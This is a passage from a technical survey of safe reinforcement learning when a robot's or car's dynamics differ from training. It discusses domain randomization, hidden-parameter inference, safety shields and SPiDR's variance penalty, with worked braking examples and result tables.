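They also tested whether randomly varying tyre grip, mass, engine torque and resistance to turning in a simple simulator was enough. After fine-tuning on the target track, a car pretrained this way covered 3.4 miles per failure. Pretraining in a more realistic simulator of a different track gave 5.2 miles, and using both gave 13.3. The combination still reached 11.3 without the random variation, so most of the benefit came from combining two different kinds of simulator. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution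 Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) instead widens the variation in stages and concentrates further training on states where an ensemble is uncertain. All of that training happens in simulation, before the robot enters the target environment.

CARL's target environments were all simulated, but Remonda and colleagues tested their method on a full-size autonomous race car. They started with 11 minutes of real driving data from predefined manoeuvres and added more after each of four rounds. The car succeeded in three of eight runs in the first round, then five, six and finally all eight, and by the last round its best time was faster than a conventional controller's. When they left out the simulated data, the car steered so erratically that they stopped the test for safety. Even with the simulated data, 10 of the 32 runs failed, and in the first round the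 car's maximum distance beyond the edge of the track averaged 1.5 metres. There were no other cars on the track, and the conventional controller succeeded from its first run.

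## Inferring which environment the agent is in

CARL's dynamics model predicts a range of outcomes because it never observes the hidden parameter. The accuracy of the risk estimate for a whole plan depends on how the planner propagates this uncertainty from one step to the next. For example, a car's brakes are weak or strong for the entire drive, but a model that doesn't infer which can treat their strength as independent random noise at every step.

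### Fixed brakes and redrawn brakes

A car travelling at 15 m/s has ten time steps to stop. Its brakes remove either 1 or 3 m/s per step, with equal probability, and their strength stays the same for the whole episode. Strong brakes stop the car in five steps, but weak brakes remove only 10 m/s in all ten, so the risk of failing to stop is 50%.

Now suppose the model redraws the strength of the brakes at every step. If $K$ of the ten steps are strong, the car loses $10+2K$ m/s, so it stops if $K$ is at least 3. The estimated risk is

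$$\Pr(K\le 2)=\frac{1+10+45}{2^{10}}\approx 5.5\%.$$

Redrawing the brake strength at each step lets weak and strong steps average out, but real brakes stay weak or strong throughout. A planner that tolerates a 10% risk would accept this plan. Redrawing can also overestimate the risk. At 25 m/s it gives 94.5%, but the true risk is still 50% because only strong brakes suffice.

Replanning corrects the estimate only slowly. A drop to 14 m/s in the first braking step means that the brakes are weak and the car can't stop in time, but a model that ignores history still predicts strong braking in later steps.

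| Weak braking steps so far | Speed (m/s) | Steps left | Estimated risk, brakes redrawn | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 5.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 23% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

If there was an escape lane, the car may have passed it by the time the estimate became alarming.

Keeping one ensemble member for a whole rollout, as in the TS∞ scheme, fixes this only if the members disagree about the brakes. If half of the networks had learned weak brakes and half strong ones, half of the particles would fail to stop. But each network normally trains on a random sample of all the recorded transitions, which contains both kinds of brakes about equally often. The networks therefore all learn nearly the same distribution, with an average speed loss of 2 m/s per step and a standard deviation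 of 1 m/s. With 1,000 braking transitions, random sampling would make their averages differ by only about 0.03 m/s. A particle that keeps its network still draws fresh noise at every step, so the estimated risk is about 6%.

Training each network on different cars would create more disagreement. In the extreme case, where each of five networks learns from a single car, the estimated risk can only be a multiple of 20%. In one case out of 32, none of the five cars has weak brakes, so the estimate is zero. A more direct fix is to make brake strength an input to the model. The planner samples one value per rollout and keeps it fixed, which gives the correct risk of 50%. After the first braking step, the planner can rule out one of the two values. In general, the agent needs a way to infer the hidden parameter from what has happened so far.

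### Why limited training hides part of the environment

The braking car is an example of a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that limited training turns even a fully observed task into a POMDP. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, but it may misread a new one. Looking through the windows of each enclosure works 95% of the time in any zoo, so it is the better strategy if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. Ordinary training never teaches this strategy because the map always works better in the training zoos.

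To formalise this, let $D$ be the training experience and $P(M\mid D)$ the probability of each environment $M$ given that experience. An episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing one environment, which then stays fixed. The agent sees the ordinary state but not which environment it is in. The expected return of a policy is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

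If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is the best one to deploy. In general, this policy depends on history, because earlier steps contain evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a photograph of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has guessed 20 times. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 photographs. The best policy on familiar photographs is to give the correct answer immediately, so the agent learned to give one answer per photograph. When that answer was wrong for a new photograph, the agent repeated it for all 20 guesses. If the training data make a new photograph 64% likely to be a shirt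 and 36% likely to be a coat, the agent should guess shirt first and, if that is wrong, coat.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 7.2 |
| A random guess each time, "shirt" with probability 57% | 0.96 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

The 57% comes from their formula for the best policy without memory. That policy makes each guess with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. A policy that remembers its first guess does even better.

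Their theory also shows why an agent may need to be cautious. A policy can be optimal in 99% of the plausible environments and still do worse than acting at random. If crossing a bridge gains 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 200 in the other, always crossing loses about 1 point on average, and deciding by coin toss each time halves that loss. The best choice can also be an action that is optimal in none of the plausible environments. For example, if one lever gains 1 point, another loses 2, and the agent can't tell which is which, pulling either loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should therefore pull neither, although the best policy in each possible environment pulls a lever. An agent with memory could try one lever, see what happens and use the right one from then on, unless trying the wrong lever causes a crash.

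Ghosh and colleagues ran their main experiments on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the 200 training levels, and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less.

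The results support accounting for uncertainty during training. The experiments don't test whether using history helps, because the LEEP policy has no memory. The games also have no separate safety cost, and the objective is an average, so it weights a rare catastrophe only by its probability and the reward lost.

### Adapting a safety critic to a new robot

MESA, the method by Luo and colleagues that adjusts a safety critic with a few updates, never estimates the hidden parameter. Instead, it prepares the critic for those updates in advance, which is called meta-learning. For source environment $i$, let $L_i(\psi)$ be the error of a critic with weights $\psi$. MESA looks for the weights that minimise

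$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

The critic, with weights $\psi$, needs to be accurate only after one update of size $\alpha$ on data from a given environment. Before deployment, MESA makes several such updates on recordings from the target environment and trains a recovery policy on the same recordings. The critic and the recovery policy then work as in Recovery RL and keep learning during the task.

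| Task | Source environments | Transitions from each | Transitions from the target | Violations among the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 | 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 | 200 | 36 |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Four-legged robot | 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

In the navigation tasks, the environments differed in how the agent's position responded to its actions. The pole's length was between 0.4 and 0.8 in the source environments and 1 in the target. The two running robots each had one unpowered joint, which was a different joint in the target than in the sources.

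The most useful comparison is with a critic trained on the pooled data from all the source environments and then updated on the same target recordings. In the navigation tasks, MESA had only slightly fewer violations than this pooled critic. Luo and colleagues suggest that differences in dynamics there hardly affect which behaviour is safe, so one critic can serve all the environments. MESA's advantage was much larger for the running robots, where losing a different joint calls for a different way of moving. MESA also did better when the target half-cheetah had joints with 50% to 95% of their normal power, although all the source robots had a completely dead joint. Because a weakened joint is a milder fault than a dead one, this tested MESA on a different kind of fault but not on a worse one.

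Luo and colleagues expect the critic to start out pessimistic because the source data consist largely of violations. By their counts, violations make up between 3.5% and 28% of the transitions, so the pessimism may be weaker than they expect. A bigger problem is that the target recordings were collected by a random policy in a simulator that let the episode continue after each violation. For the braking car, this would mean recording the new car as it repeatedly fails to stop. Luo and colleagues point out that logs of earlier accidents may exist, but there are none yet for a fault that has just appeared.

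### Estimating the dynamics while the agent acts

A few ordinary transitions may be enough to identify the dynamics without any failures. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this with a function encoder. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ neural networks, called basis functions:

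$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The basis functions $g_i$ are trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each, with varied physical parameters, and then stay fixed. In a new environment, the agent only has to find the coefficients $b_i$ that best fit the transitions it has observed, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. For example, one basis function with the constant value −1 would be enough to predict how braking changes the car's speed. Its coefficient is 1 for weak brakes and 3 for strong ones, so the agent can tell which brakes the car has after a single braking step.

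The coefficients have two uses. The policy receives them along with the state, so it can behave differently in different environments without changing its weights. They also give the safety filter, or shield, an up-to-date prediction of what each action will do. When the robot comes within a set distance of a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. An action passes if

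$$\text{predicted clearance}-2L\Gamma_t>0.$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is a margin for prediction error, and $L$ limits how quickly the clearance can change with the state. The factor of 2 accounts for possible errors in both the robot's and the obstacle's predictions. If several actions pass, the shield picks at random from those with the largest clearance. If none passes, it takes the one closest to passing.

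The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. To allow a 2% chance of exceeding the bound, the agent sorts its last 100 prediction errors and takes the 99th smallest. This is valid if the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. This assumption fails when the agent moves into new situations, so the shield uses an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as errors arrive.

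Let $\delta$ be the allowed chance of exceeding the bound, and $\bar\epsilon$ the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. Kwon and colleagues proved that if the margin holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=0$, this limit permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no action passes at 5% of the steps, the limit rises to 6.9%. The average can also be low even when errors are concentrated in the steps where they matter most. In one task, the shield was active at about 7% of steps. If all the underestimated errors fell in that 7%, the margin would fail in more than a quarter of the shield's decisions.

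Another weakness is that the agent applies no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, when it is still collecting errors and knows least about the new environment. The braking car has only ten steps, fewer than this collection period requires.

The main experiments used the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with a simple robot and a car on four tasks each. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. The tests used values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 times normal, and had more obstacles. Training also penalized the shielded agent for actions with high expected cost. The comparison methods received the true hidden parameters, which the shielded agent had to infer. In the tests, the shielded agent generally combined high reward with low cost. Two of the comparison methods also kept costs low, but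 earned less reward.

The advantage is less clear within the training range. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps, averaged over three training runs, for the underlying algorithm (RCPO) and for the full method with 10 or 50 candidate actions.

| Task | RCPO | Shield, 10 candidates | Shield, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Robot: buttons | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
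| Robot: push | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Robot: circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Car: goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| Car: buttons | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Car: push | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Car: circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

With 10 candidates, the shield lowered the cost in only half of the eight tasks. With 50, it did so in seven, but many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of candidates, which they attribute to prediction errors and random sampling. Without the shield, RCPO's rates were already mostly below or close to 2%, so the theoretical limit guarantees little beyond what RCPO achieved on its own.

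On data from outside the training range, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as networks that received the true parameters. On a half-cheetah with 14 hidden parameters, the shielded agent balanced reward and cost better with an encoder of only five coefficients than RCPO did with the true values. The shield increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

### Adapting through context, with a cost budget

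In-context reinforcement learning relies on the policy network to infer which environment it is in. The network is trained across many tasks to use the history of the current episode and of earlier ones in the same environment, and its weights don't change after training. Safe versions also give the network a cost budget, but they don't check whether a particular action is likely to exceed it.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check. An encoder compresses the history and current state into a latent state $z_t$. An ensemble of critics then estimates how much cost the rest of the episode will bring after action $a$, and the shield uses the highest estimate, $Q_C^{+}(z_t,a)$. With $B_t$ for the part of the budget still unspent, the barrier value is

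$$b(a)=B_t-Q_C^{+}(z_t,a).$$

A negative value means the action would probably exceed the budget. The shield then multiplies the action's probability by $e^{b(a)}$ and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 2 units of budget remain and the policy chooses a fast route with probability 70% and a slow one with 30%. If the predicted costs are 5 and 1.5, the shield multiplies the probability of the fast route by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and leaves that of the slow route unchanged. After rescaling, the agent still takes the fast route about 10% of the time. In tasks with continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and weights them by the same factor.

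A stricter version removes every candidate with a negative barrier value, unless none would be left. It performed about as well in most tasks, but Kwon and colleagues preferred the soft shield because it is less sensitive to errors in the critic. They proved that the budget margin at the next step is at least the chosen action's current margin minus error terms for the critic and the latent dynamics model. As they note, this doesn't guarantee that a whole episode is safe, and the soft shield can still choose an action with a negative margin.

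The tests changed the task rather than the physics. In a grid world and two navigation tasks, the agent couldn't see the goal or the obstacles and had to infer their positions from experience. The goal and obstacles were near the centre in training and near the edges in the tests. For two running robots, the hidden parameter was the target speed, and the test values were new but came from the same range as in training. Each test covered 100 tasks. The table compares the shielded agent with SCARED, the policy the shield was added to.

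| Task | Return: SCARED / shield | Cost per episode: SCARED / shield |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.62 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot | 248 / 324 | 1.34 / 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 253 / 154 | 1.84 / 0.35 |
| Point robot, from episode 3 | higher early on with the shield | 4.00 / 2.99 |
| Car, from episode 2 | higher early on with the shield | 2.95 / 2.37 |

Before the starting episodes given in the last two rows, the shielded agent incurred higher costs than SCARED. These early costs may have cancelled most of the later reductions, because in a separate experiment that varied the budget and averaged over the whole adaptation period, the shield lowered the cost by only 2.1% for the point robot and 1.0% for the car. On the half-cheetah, the shield was too cautious, probably because the latent dynamics model had its largest errors there.

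The shield mostly kept within the budget, except when the budget was close to zero. That exception matters for a car that must not hit anyone, because a single collision would exceed the budget.

### When every network agrees and is wrong

All these methods assume that the new environment resembles the training environments closely enough for the learned model to represent it. *When World Models Lie* describes a case where this assumption failed and disagreement within an ensemble gave no warning. A world model learned from 1,500 recorded drives to predict a simulated car's motion using images of the scene. The test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's networks kept making similar predictions there, so an out-of-distribution score based on their disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across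 positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

Another safety filter in the test compared its estimate of future safety with the target used to train that estimate. The resulting score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Both quantities came from the same faulty world model, so they could match even when both were wrong about the car. But the difference between the predicted state and the state inferred from the next image rose sharply as soon as the car entered.

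The proposed remedy uses this difference to decide how pessimistic to be. A learned function $V(z)$ estimates how safe a latent state is, and a negative value means that even the best actions can't prevent a failure. An ordinary filter evaluates $V$ at the predicted next state $\hat z$ and hands control to a safety policy if the value is too low. The new filter uses the worst value within a certain radius of the prediction:

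$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\,\le\,\min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

The radius $q$ grows when recent prediction errors are large and shrinks when they are small. Specifically, $q$ is the error that a share $\alpha_t$ of past errors exceeded. After each step, the filter updates this share by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than $q$ and 0 otherwise. With the settings from the robot-arm experiments, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, one such miss lowers the share from 0.20 to 0.16, which makes the radius larger. A step without a miss raises it to 0.21. The cap $q_{\max}$ comes from a separate set of recorded runs and prevents the filter from considering absurd states. The filter starts each run at the cap, so unlike the adaptive shield it is most cautious when it has the least data.

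For the car, the larger radius lowered the safety estimate in time for the safety policy to steer away from the obstacle. The statistical guarantee behind the radius is much weaker than this result. With the settings for the simulated arm, it ensures that in at least 95% of runs, the error falls outside the radius in at most a fraction $0.3+17/T$ of the $T$ steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents, and it assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the safety policy intervenes.

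Ensemble disagreement is still useful for detecting some changes. In hardware tests, each filter ran while a robot arm replayed recordings of successful and failed attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out, the filter based on disagreement detected the unusual action and prevented many failures, as did the new filter. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Because the robot was replaying recordings, these tests don't show how well it would have completed the task after an intervention. In simulation, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures when the observations no longer matched the model, but it often brought the arm to a standstill.

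Prediction error can warn the agent only after it has entered the zone. This is soon enough if the obstacle is further away than the distance the car needs to react. The car in the earlier example needs 17 metres to stop on ice but is only 12 metres from the wall, so the first error comes too late, however quickly the filter responds.

Some changes can go undetected even inside the zone. The simulated zone changed the car's speed directly, so the prediction error appeared at once. Real ice barely affects a car that is rolling straight ahead, so the prediction fails only when the driver brakes or turns. Brake strength likewise shows only when the car brakes. A policy that takes history into account could therefore test the brakes early. At 15 m/s, the car can find out that its brakes are weak and still stop if it has at least fifteen steps to go, but with ten steps to go it can't stop, even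 though it finds out just as quickly.

The alternative is to plan for a bad outcome before any error appears. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) choose actions that still work under the worst next state that is plausible under the world model. For example, a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate can't see how much oil is on the spatula, so it should tilt the spatula in a way that works for any plausible amount. In their hardware tests, a safety filter based on this idea reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the set of plausible states excludes those that look unlike the training data, because otherwise the planner would reject almost every action. The robot is therefore prepared for more or less oil if the amount varied in training, but perhaps not for a slippery zone that was absent from its training runs.

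## Training in simulation with a margin for simulator error

In zero-shot transfer, a policy has to be safe from its first step in the target environment, without any training data from that environment. The whole safety margin then has to come from simulation, where nobody can measure the simulator's error.

### What averaging over simulators hides

The usual method is domain randomization, which trains one policy across simulators with randomly varied properties. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace it to a 2017 object-detection experiment. The detector learned only from synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, another group varied mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and a real robot used the resulting policy to push objects without further training.

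With a safety constraint, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\le d,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the expected reward and cost in it, and $d$ is the cost budget. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine simulators and 30 in the tenth. The mean is 3, which meets a budget of 5. If the real robot resembles the tenth simulator, its cost is six times the budget. Averaging would make sense for a fleet of robots that share one budget, but the engineer has a single robot with one set of properties.

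Another problem, besides averaging, is that every simulator may be slightly wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An agent chooses once between two actions. Each may lead to a state that brings one unit of reward and one of cost at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. In one version, the first action leads to the costly state with a probability of 60% in every simulator and 70% in reality. The second action leads there with a probability of 50% in every simulator and 60% in reality. If the budget allows a probability of 60%, training selects the first action because it earns more reward, and the agent then exceeds the budget in reality. This happens however small the error is.

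Widening the range of simulators doesn't always help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the training range for a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the constraint in the test environment.

### Earlier ways to prepare for bad cases

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on the worst simulated outcomes. At each update, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and typically learns only from the 10% of runs with the lowest reward. Early in training it uses all the runs, because learning only from the worst ones made training unstable.

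The EPOpt experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly, while the EPOpt policy succeeded at almost every mass tested. When the training simulators varied friction, damping and inertia but kept torso mass fixed, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training varied the mass too. Training for one kind of variation can therefore give some protection against another. But EPOpt has no separate safety cost, so like CARL's reward-based caution, it doesn't protect against dangers that don't lower the reward.

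*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, which adds a constraint and needs only one training environment. RAMU generates five altered versions of each recorded step, in which each component of the change in state is up to 20% larger or smaller. It then estimates the future cost of each version and gives the worst estimates the most weight. With the paper's settings, the highest estimate gets 46% of the weight and the lowest 6%, instead of 20% each. Queeney and Benosman proved that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case within a certain set of probability distributions over dynamics models.

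The tests covered five simulated tasks with altered physics. One version of domain randomization varied the parameter that the tests altered, and another varied a different one. Adversarial training let an opponent choose 5% of the actions.

| Method | Policies within the cost budget | Average cost relative to standard safe training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 0.72 |
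| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 0.48 |

Domain randomization barely improved on standard training when it varied the wrong simulator parameter. RAMU didn't require knowing which parameter to vary, but it still exceeded the safety budget in a fifth of cases.

A more direct approach is to train against the worst dynamics in a specified set. This is difficult with a safety constraint because the worst dynamics change with the policy during training. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) notes that the mathematical property behind the usual Lagrangian methods generally fails for this reason. The designer also has to specify the set in advance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that this assumes some knowledge of how the target will differ.

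### How SPiDR adds its margin

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) keeps the average over simulators but adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators disagree. The justification starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

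The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. It measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both next states are certain, it is the distance between them. The constant $L$ limits how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

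The proof replaces real steps with simulated ones. Each replacement shifts the next state by $D_W$ on average, so it changes the expected future cost by at most $L$ times that distance. Adding up the discounted changes over all steps gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If the simulators are wrong by 5 centimetres at every step and $L$ is 2 units of cost per metre, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, and by up to 9.9, nearly twice a budget of 5, with a discount factor of 0.99.

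Without data from the real robot, the designer cannot calculate $D_W$. SPiDR therefore uses the variance of the simulators' predictions. In a given state, $n$ simulators with different parameters all apply the same action. If $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, then

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

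The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$, which stays fixed during training, unlike the multiplier in a Lagrangian method. Training then works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws many simulators and runs the current policy in each of them.
2. At every step, $n$ further simulators start from the same state and apply the same action.
3. The algorithm calculates the variance of their next states and adds $\lambda v$ to the recorded cost.
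4. The run continues from the next state in the original simulator.
5. Any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then improves the policy, using the penalised costs.

Suppose the cost of 30 in the tenth simulator comes from a car sliding 2 metres sideways in a fast bend, while in the other nine the car stays on course. The variance across the ten simulators at that step is 0.36. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty is 3.6, which raises the average cost from 3 to 6.6 and puts the fast policy over its budget of 5. If a slower car slides only 20 centimetres in the tenth simulator, the penalty is about 0.04.

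The penalty doesn't depend on the direction of the slide, so moving away from an obstacle counts as much as moving towards it. The sum also depends on the units chosen, because it combines positions, speeds and angles. But the original cost remains in the total, so a predictable collision still counts against the policy.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem assumes an ideal penalty of at least $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest discrepancy between reality and any simulator in each state. If a policy's average cost in simulation, including this penalty, is within the budget, its real cost is too. The theorem requires that some policy can meet the penalised budget, that the discrepancy is finite, and that expected future cost doesn't jump when the state changes slightly. The last condition can fail at the edge of a cliff, where moving a few centimetres can make a robot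 fall.

A second theorem connects the ideal penalty to the variance. With a chosen level of confidence, it gives

$$\max_\xi D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\le C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

This result has three assumptions of its own:

- The real dynamics and every simulator lie within $\varepsilon$ of the average simulator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure is infinite if something can happen in reality that is impossible in the average simulator.
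- The set of possible states is bounded.
- The simulators' predictions differ by some minimum amount in every state and for every action.

Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms of the bound but not $C_2\varepsilon$, which comes from errors in the simulators themselves. Because the third assumption keeps the variance above zero, a large enough $\lambda$ can cover this term as well. But choosing such a $\lambda$ requires knowing how large $\varepsilon$ might be.

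The bound is also very loose for small $n$, because its constants grow with the number of possible states. With 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the term $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ alone is more than thirty times the greatest possible distance between two states. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect eight simulators to be enough, and the evidence for using so few comes from experiments.

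Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average cost, which can be low even if a rare episode is disastrous. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the highest cost reached during an episode, while allowing for simulator error. Its solution can exceed the limit by a small chosen tolerance.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

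In the first hardware test, a small remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. The cost of a collision increased with the car's speed. In the second, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range, because extreme movements can make its legs collide. All training took place in simulation, where As and colleagues ran each method five times. They then tested each resulting policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

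SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real machines. It also did worse at the car's task, often overshooting the target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the walking robot, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. Repeating the walking test with a different learning algorithm, PPO, gave the same safety result.

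RAMU, with its default settings, followed the commands in 12% of trials on the walking robot and fell in the others. SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variance penalty, while the comparison with domain randomization does. Ten trials are also too few to rule out occasional falls, since a policy that falls in one trial in ten would complete all ten about 35% of the time.

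SPiDR was also tested on six simulated tasks with other differences between training and testing. Most of the test environments varied a property that had stayed fixed in training, such as friction or the length of a pole. In the simulated race-car task, the training simulators ignored the forces between tyres and ground, but the test simulator included them. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, while domain randomization violated it in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on four standard robot tasks but exceeded the budget in the race-car task.

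In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR's average penalty was larger than the actual difference between training and test costs in every task, but only slightly larger for a walking humanoid.

In three of the tasks, they calculated the variance using different numbers of simulators, from 1 to 128. With eight or more, the policy met the constraint in all three tasks. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization. The formula for the variance helps explain why small numbers can work. With $n$ simulators, it gives on average a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the full variance, which is zero for one simulator, half for two and 88% for eight. Using more than eight therefore adds little to the average penalty. A harder task or a rarer fault might still need more simulators.

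A simple alternative is to train with a smaller budget. Lowering the training budget to 7.5 or 0 reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the actual limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also applies the same extra caution everywhere, while SPiDR concentrates it on the states where the simulators disagree.

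### When every simulator omits the same delay

Simulators, like the networks in an ensemble, can all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. In every simulator, the brakes respond at once, so the predicted speed after a tenth of a second is 9.4 metres per second. The real brakes respond a tenth of a second late, so the car is still travelling at 10. The prediction is wrong by 0.6, but the variance across simulators is zero, so the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. The real car travels one metre further than predicted before it stops. A policy that stops the car half a metre from a wall in every simulator would hit the real wall at about 2.4 metres per second.

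The second theorem's assumptions exclude this case, because the simulators agree and the real outcome is impossible in all of them. But a designer who doesn't know about the delay can't tell that the assumptions fail. Adding the same random noise to every simulator would create some variance without revealing where the delay matters. The example with two actions has a similar weakness. Its simulators are identical, so the variance of the next state comes entirely from chance. If the two outcomes are numbered 1 and 2, this variance is 0.24 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer one.

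Omitting an effect from the simulators is less harmful if their predictions already differ, for another reason, on the manoeuvres it affects. If road friction varies between simulators, their predictions for hard braking will differ, and the penalty may train the car to brake earlier. This could explain why SPiDR succeeded in the simulated race-car task although none of its training simulators included tyre forces. The penalty probably discouraged the fast manoeuvres in which those forces matter most. This protection depends on whether the known and unknown errors happen to affect the same manoeuvres.

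Similar omissions have caused failures on real robots. He and Xu describe a 2018 experiment in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough for policies to transfer from simulation to a real four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve the model of the robot's motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain. In 2019, another group replaced a hand-written motor model with a neural network, and policies trained with it worked on the real ANYmal robot without further training.

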